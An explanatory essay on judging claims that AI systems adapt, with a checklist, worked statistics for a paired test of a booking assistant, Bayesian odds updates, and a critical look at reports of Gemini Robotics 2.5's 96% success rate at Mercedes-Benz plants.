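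Sometimes a check or a witness supports suspicions about published results. TNW reports that critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results that came from an internal version instead of the public one. LeCun, who used to work at Meta, later said the company had fudged the results.

People who dismiss claims have incentives too, as LeCun's stake in a rival approach shows. A commentator known for scepticism loses standing when a bold claim turns out to be true, and a news site can attract readers with a debunking as well as with the original story. If a critic would dismiss 90% of real breakthroughs and 90% of false ones, their dismissal of a particular claim is no evidence about whether it is true.

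Bloom's and Tao's remarks about problem 124 were more useful because they gave specific reasons that any mathematician could check. But a good record of judging results doesn't carry over to forecasts. According to thezvi, Tao suggested "maybe 2050" for the Riemann hypothesis 35 days before the proof appeared, and forecasters on Metaculus were still expecting 2035 a week before. Some people then overcorrected. In another prediction market, the price of a bet that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and a proof about prime numbers gives little indication of how hard that question is.

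## How to assess a claim that a system is adaptable

The people who caught the errors in those headlines asked exactly what the system had done, under what conditions, and who had checked. The same questions apply to a claim that a system is adaptable, but the order matters, because even a large and careful test is no use if it tests the wrong claim.

### The procedure

Suppose a company says its AI assistant for booking hospital appointments "adapts to any booking system". Someone assessing the claim could take these steps.

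1. Restate the claim with the system, the task, the conditions and the comparator. "Adapts to any booking system" is too vague to test. A testable version is that the assistant, with its standard software and no engineer, completes as many ordinary bookings in an unfamiliar system as a newly hired clerk does. It is best to write this down before looking at the results, when there is no temptation to fit the claim to them.
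2. Ask what was new, and to whom. A hospital's system may be new to the assistant although its developers practised on a close copy. If the company won't describe the training, the assessor should assume that it could have included anything public at the time.
3. Look for a changed version of the task with the same goal. An assistant that follows a fixed routine can score very well until a menu moves, so a high score on the original task can't show adaptability. The useful figure is the adaptation gap between the two versions. Somebody also has to confirm that the changed task is still possible.
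4. List the adaptation budget and every human intervention, including work done before the test. If an engineer spent two days rewriting the assistant's instructions for the new hospital, the engineer did some of the adapting.
5. Check that the comparators had the same conditions. The clerk should have the same manual as the assistant, and an older version of the assistant should run with the same memory software and number of attempts. Otherwise the difference in scores may come from the conditions.
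6. Check the sample size and the spread. A gap measured on ten bookings could easily be luck, and an average over several hospitals can hide one where the assistant hardly works.
7. Find out who verified the result, and what they could see. A hospital that counted the failed bookings itself is a better witness than one that received a summary. Ten news stories based on one press release are still one source.
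8. Limit the conclusion to the step in the chain of inferences that the evidence reaches. Success at three unfamiliar hospitals supports a claim about booking systems. It doesn't show that the assistant could learn to do payroll, or that it would save any of the hospitals money.

If time is short, the most important checks are testing the system on a changed version of the task and listing the help people gave it. Without these checks, a bigger sample makes the result more precise, but the result still doesn't measure adaptability.

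### A test with 100 pairs of tasks

Suppose the assessor finds that evaluators gave the assistant the same 100 bookings both in the system it was developed on and in a version with different menus and an extra confirmation page. The results in this example are invented.

| | Succeeded in the changed version | Failed in the changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in the original | 68 | 22 |
| Failed in the original | 4 | 6 |

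The assistant succeeded on 68 + 22 = 90 original tasks and 68 + 4 = 72 changed ones, so the adaptation gap is 18 points. The 74 tasks with the same result in both versions cancel out, and the gap depends only on the other 26. If b is the number solved only in the original, c the number solved only in the changed version, and n the number of pairs, then

gap = (b − c)/n = (22 − 4)/100 = 0.18

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(26 − 3.24) / 100 ≈ 0.048.

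An approximate 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 to 27 points. The change therefore almost certainly hurt, but the test is too imprecise to show whether the assistant lost one booking in eleven or more than one in four. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many pairs.

If the evaluators had used 100 different bookings for each version and got the same two success rates, the interval would be wider, about 7 to 29 points. Pairing narrows the interval because a hard booking tends to be hard in both versions.

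Pairing also shows which tasks to examine. If 15 of the 22 lost bookings failed at the confirmation page, the assistant has a specific weakness that the company may be able to fix. The four bookings that succeeded only in the changed version probably reflect luck, since agents don't always get the same result twice. Luck probably explains a few of the 22 losses too, and subtracting the four roughly corrects for it. Running the original version twice would show how many results change by chance.

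The calculation treats the pairs as independent. If the 100 bookings came from only ten appointment types, ten of each, one difficult type could produce ten failures, and the real uncertainty would be larger than calculated. Długosz and colleagues found this problem when they retested models on school mathematics questions built from shared templates.

### How much a result should change an opinion

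The gap is a measurement, and an assessor still has to decide what it implies about the assistant. Suppose the choice is between a broad skill at using booking systems and a narrow one tied to the systems it has practised on. Before the test, the assessor thinks the odds of a broad skill are 1 to 2, a probability of one third. The assessor also decides in advance that a gap under 10 points will count as small, and judges that a broad skill would produce a small gap with probability 0.7 and a narrow one with probability 0.1. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, then says how to respond to a small gap:

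new odds = old odds × (0.7 / 0.1) = 1/2 × 7 = 7/2.

Odds of 7 to 2 are a probability of about 78%. But the gap in the invented test was 18 points, which isn't small. A broad skill would produce a larger gap like this with probability 0.3 and a narrow one with probability 0.9, so the odds that the skill is broad fall to 1/2 × (0.3/0.9) = 1/6, a probability of about 14%. Anyone who would accept the 78% after a small gap should also accept the 14% after a larger one.

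These inputs are judgements, because nobody has measured how often systems with narrow skills produce small gaps, and the answer depends on the change. If the evaluators had only recoloured the buttons, a narrow assistant might well still have worked. If the probability of a small gap from a narrow assistant were 0.35 instead of 0.1, a small gap would raise the odds of a broad skill only to even. An assessor who started with odds of 1 to 20 would reach 7 to 20 with the original figures and still think a broad skill unlikely. The calculation won't settle such disagreements, but it shows whether two people differ about the assistant or about the test.

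A second small gap on the same kind of change wouldn't deserve another factor of seven, because the two results aren't independent.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this type. Most reports cited a 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

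Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) gives enough detail to restate the claim. In a pilot on active lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each car needed. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The 96% is therefore a result for the robot and both models together.

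Other outlets exaggerated the claim when they repeated it. Fakti.bg's *How Google’s Humanoid Robots Started Working at the Mercedes Factory* described the pilot as "large-scale tests" and the robots as "assembling" complex components, which is harder than sorting brackets. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) wrongly combines two separate results when it opens by saying that robots can learn more than 200 new tasks in weeks and perform them in real factories with 96% success. The tests on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box, took place in the laboratory, and the 96% is for one job in the factories.

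Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, says that a robot can complete a variety of tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before" and adapt to unfamiliar situations "on the fly". The factory result can't be evidence that the system can do untrained tasks, because the developers had prepared it for this job. 宋 reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training. To speed up development, Google DeepMind also generated thousands of simulations from recorded scenes and combined them with real demonstrations. The system therefore had much more time and data to adapt than a new worker, who might need a few minutes to learn which bracket goes where.

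Cardenas also said that performance dropped very little when the system moved to the real production lines. This move is the nearest thing to a changed version of the task, and the small drop is encouraging because lighting, clutter and bin positions often differ between a laboratory and a factory. To calculate an adaptation gap, an assessor would need the success rates in both settings and a description of how closely the rehearsal had copied the factory. Infobae reports that the robot also filled empty slots by itself as they appeared, which is some evidence of a modest form of within-task adaptivity.

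To judge whether 96% is good, Mercedes-Benz would need to compare it with its own workers, or a conventional machine, on the same brackets at the same pace. Google DeepMind instead offers a laboratory comparison with its earlier models, in which success rates rose by 30% to 100% depending on the task. These are relative increases, so a success rate can double only if it starts at 50% or less, and can rise by 30% only if it starts below about 77%. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous model succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% at screwing one in. A 92% success rate can't rise by even 9%, so the advertised range can't apply to every task the older model could do.

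The same article reports that the older model scored 78.9% on collecting assorted tools into kits. That test used different objects and a different robot, one with two-fingered grippers, so the scores don't show a rise from 78.9% to 96%.

宋 reports that Google DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line. The number of trials affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the 95% interval would run from about 87% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000, it would run from about 95% to 97%. A single figure for two plants could also be an average of 99% at one and 93% at the other.

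The meaning of a 96% success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each bracket is one attempt and a tray holds ten, the robot would fill a whole tray correctly only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). If each tray is one attempt, the robot places about 99.6% of the brackets correctly. In the first case, somebody would need to stay beside the robot all day, while in the second, one person might be able to look after several robots.

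The 96% figure comes from Google DeepMind, and the companies best placed to confirm it are its partners in the trial. Apptronik sells the robot, while Mercedes-Benz has more reason to count failures carefully because a missing bracket could delay its own cars. A log of attempts published by Mercedes-Benz would therefore be fairly strong confirmation.

### What the 96% supports, and what to test next

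If the figure is accurate, a prepared humanoid robot did a real factory job with a high success rate in a pilot. That is more than a laboratory score could show, because the robot was tested on the work itself. Whether the robot is worth buying also depends on its speed, its cost, and who deals with the failures.

The result is weak evidence that the robot could adapt to a new line and almost no evidence that it could adapt to new parts. After weeks of preparation, a robot with a narrow skill would be nearly as likely to reach 96% as one with a broad skill. If those probabilities were 0.8 and 0.9, for example, odds of 1 to 2 that the skill is broad would rise only to about 1.1 to 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports Parada's own remark that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a wide range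 of tasks. This trade-off is another reason not to assume that the robot would reach 96% on a job chosen at random from the 200.

The most informative next test would use brackets the system has never handled. Mercedes-Benz could choose them from another car model without telling the developers which ones, then alternate them with the familiar brackets on the same line, without training the robot further. Staff would record every time they stepped in. If the robot succeeded on 96% of 200 familiar brackets and 90% of 200 new ones, the gap would be 6 points, give or take about 5. Repeating the test after 20 demonstrations and again after 200 would show how much training the robot needs to close the gap.

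Testing the robot with new parts would probably reveal more than testing it in a third factory with the same parts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* breaks down an older model's progress scores by type of change. The model scored 0.83 in situations like those in its training, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with different instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 on action generalisation, where the robot has to move differently. Different lighting in another factory mainly changes how things look, while a bracket with a different shape may need a different grip, which is closer to the type of change that lowered the older model's score most. The newer model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, may have overcome this weakness, and the same breakdown of its scores would show whether it has.

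### Using the same steps on a dismissal

A sceptic's claim that the robot has merely memorised one routine and can't adapt would also need restating, because "can't adapt" could mean that the robot can't handle a new bracket immediately or that it couldn't learn to after a month of training. The pilot is some evidence against the second meaning, since the system reached a high success rate on a real job after a few weeks of extra training. The lack of a published test on new brackets barely changes the odds that the robot would fail one.

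The other steps also rule out some objections. The 36% for screwing in a light bulb comes from an older model doing another task, so it is no better a comparison than the 78.9%. The company's interest in the result is a reason to ask for the log, but it doesn't make the 96% false. A 4% failure rate may be unacceptable or trivial, depending on whether it is measured per bracket or per tray and how quickly a worker can correct a mistake.

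Google DeepMind's staff have been fairly open about the system's limits. In July, The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026) reported that DeepMind director Kanishka Rao said robots learn far less efficiently than people, who can adjust after one or two mistakes. In November, according to UA.News, he said closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult. Such admissions are believable because they don't help to sell robots. Slow learning may not matter, though, to a carmaker that uses the same brackets for years.

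A sceptic could similarly misread the booking assistant's results by concluding that it only works on the system it was developed on. Its performance did fall when the menus changed, but it still completed 72 of the 100 changed bookings. Some of the other 28 may have failed only because the assistant lacked permission to use the new confirmation page.
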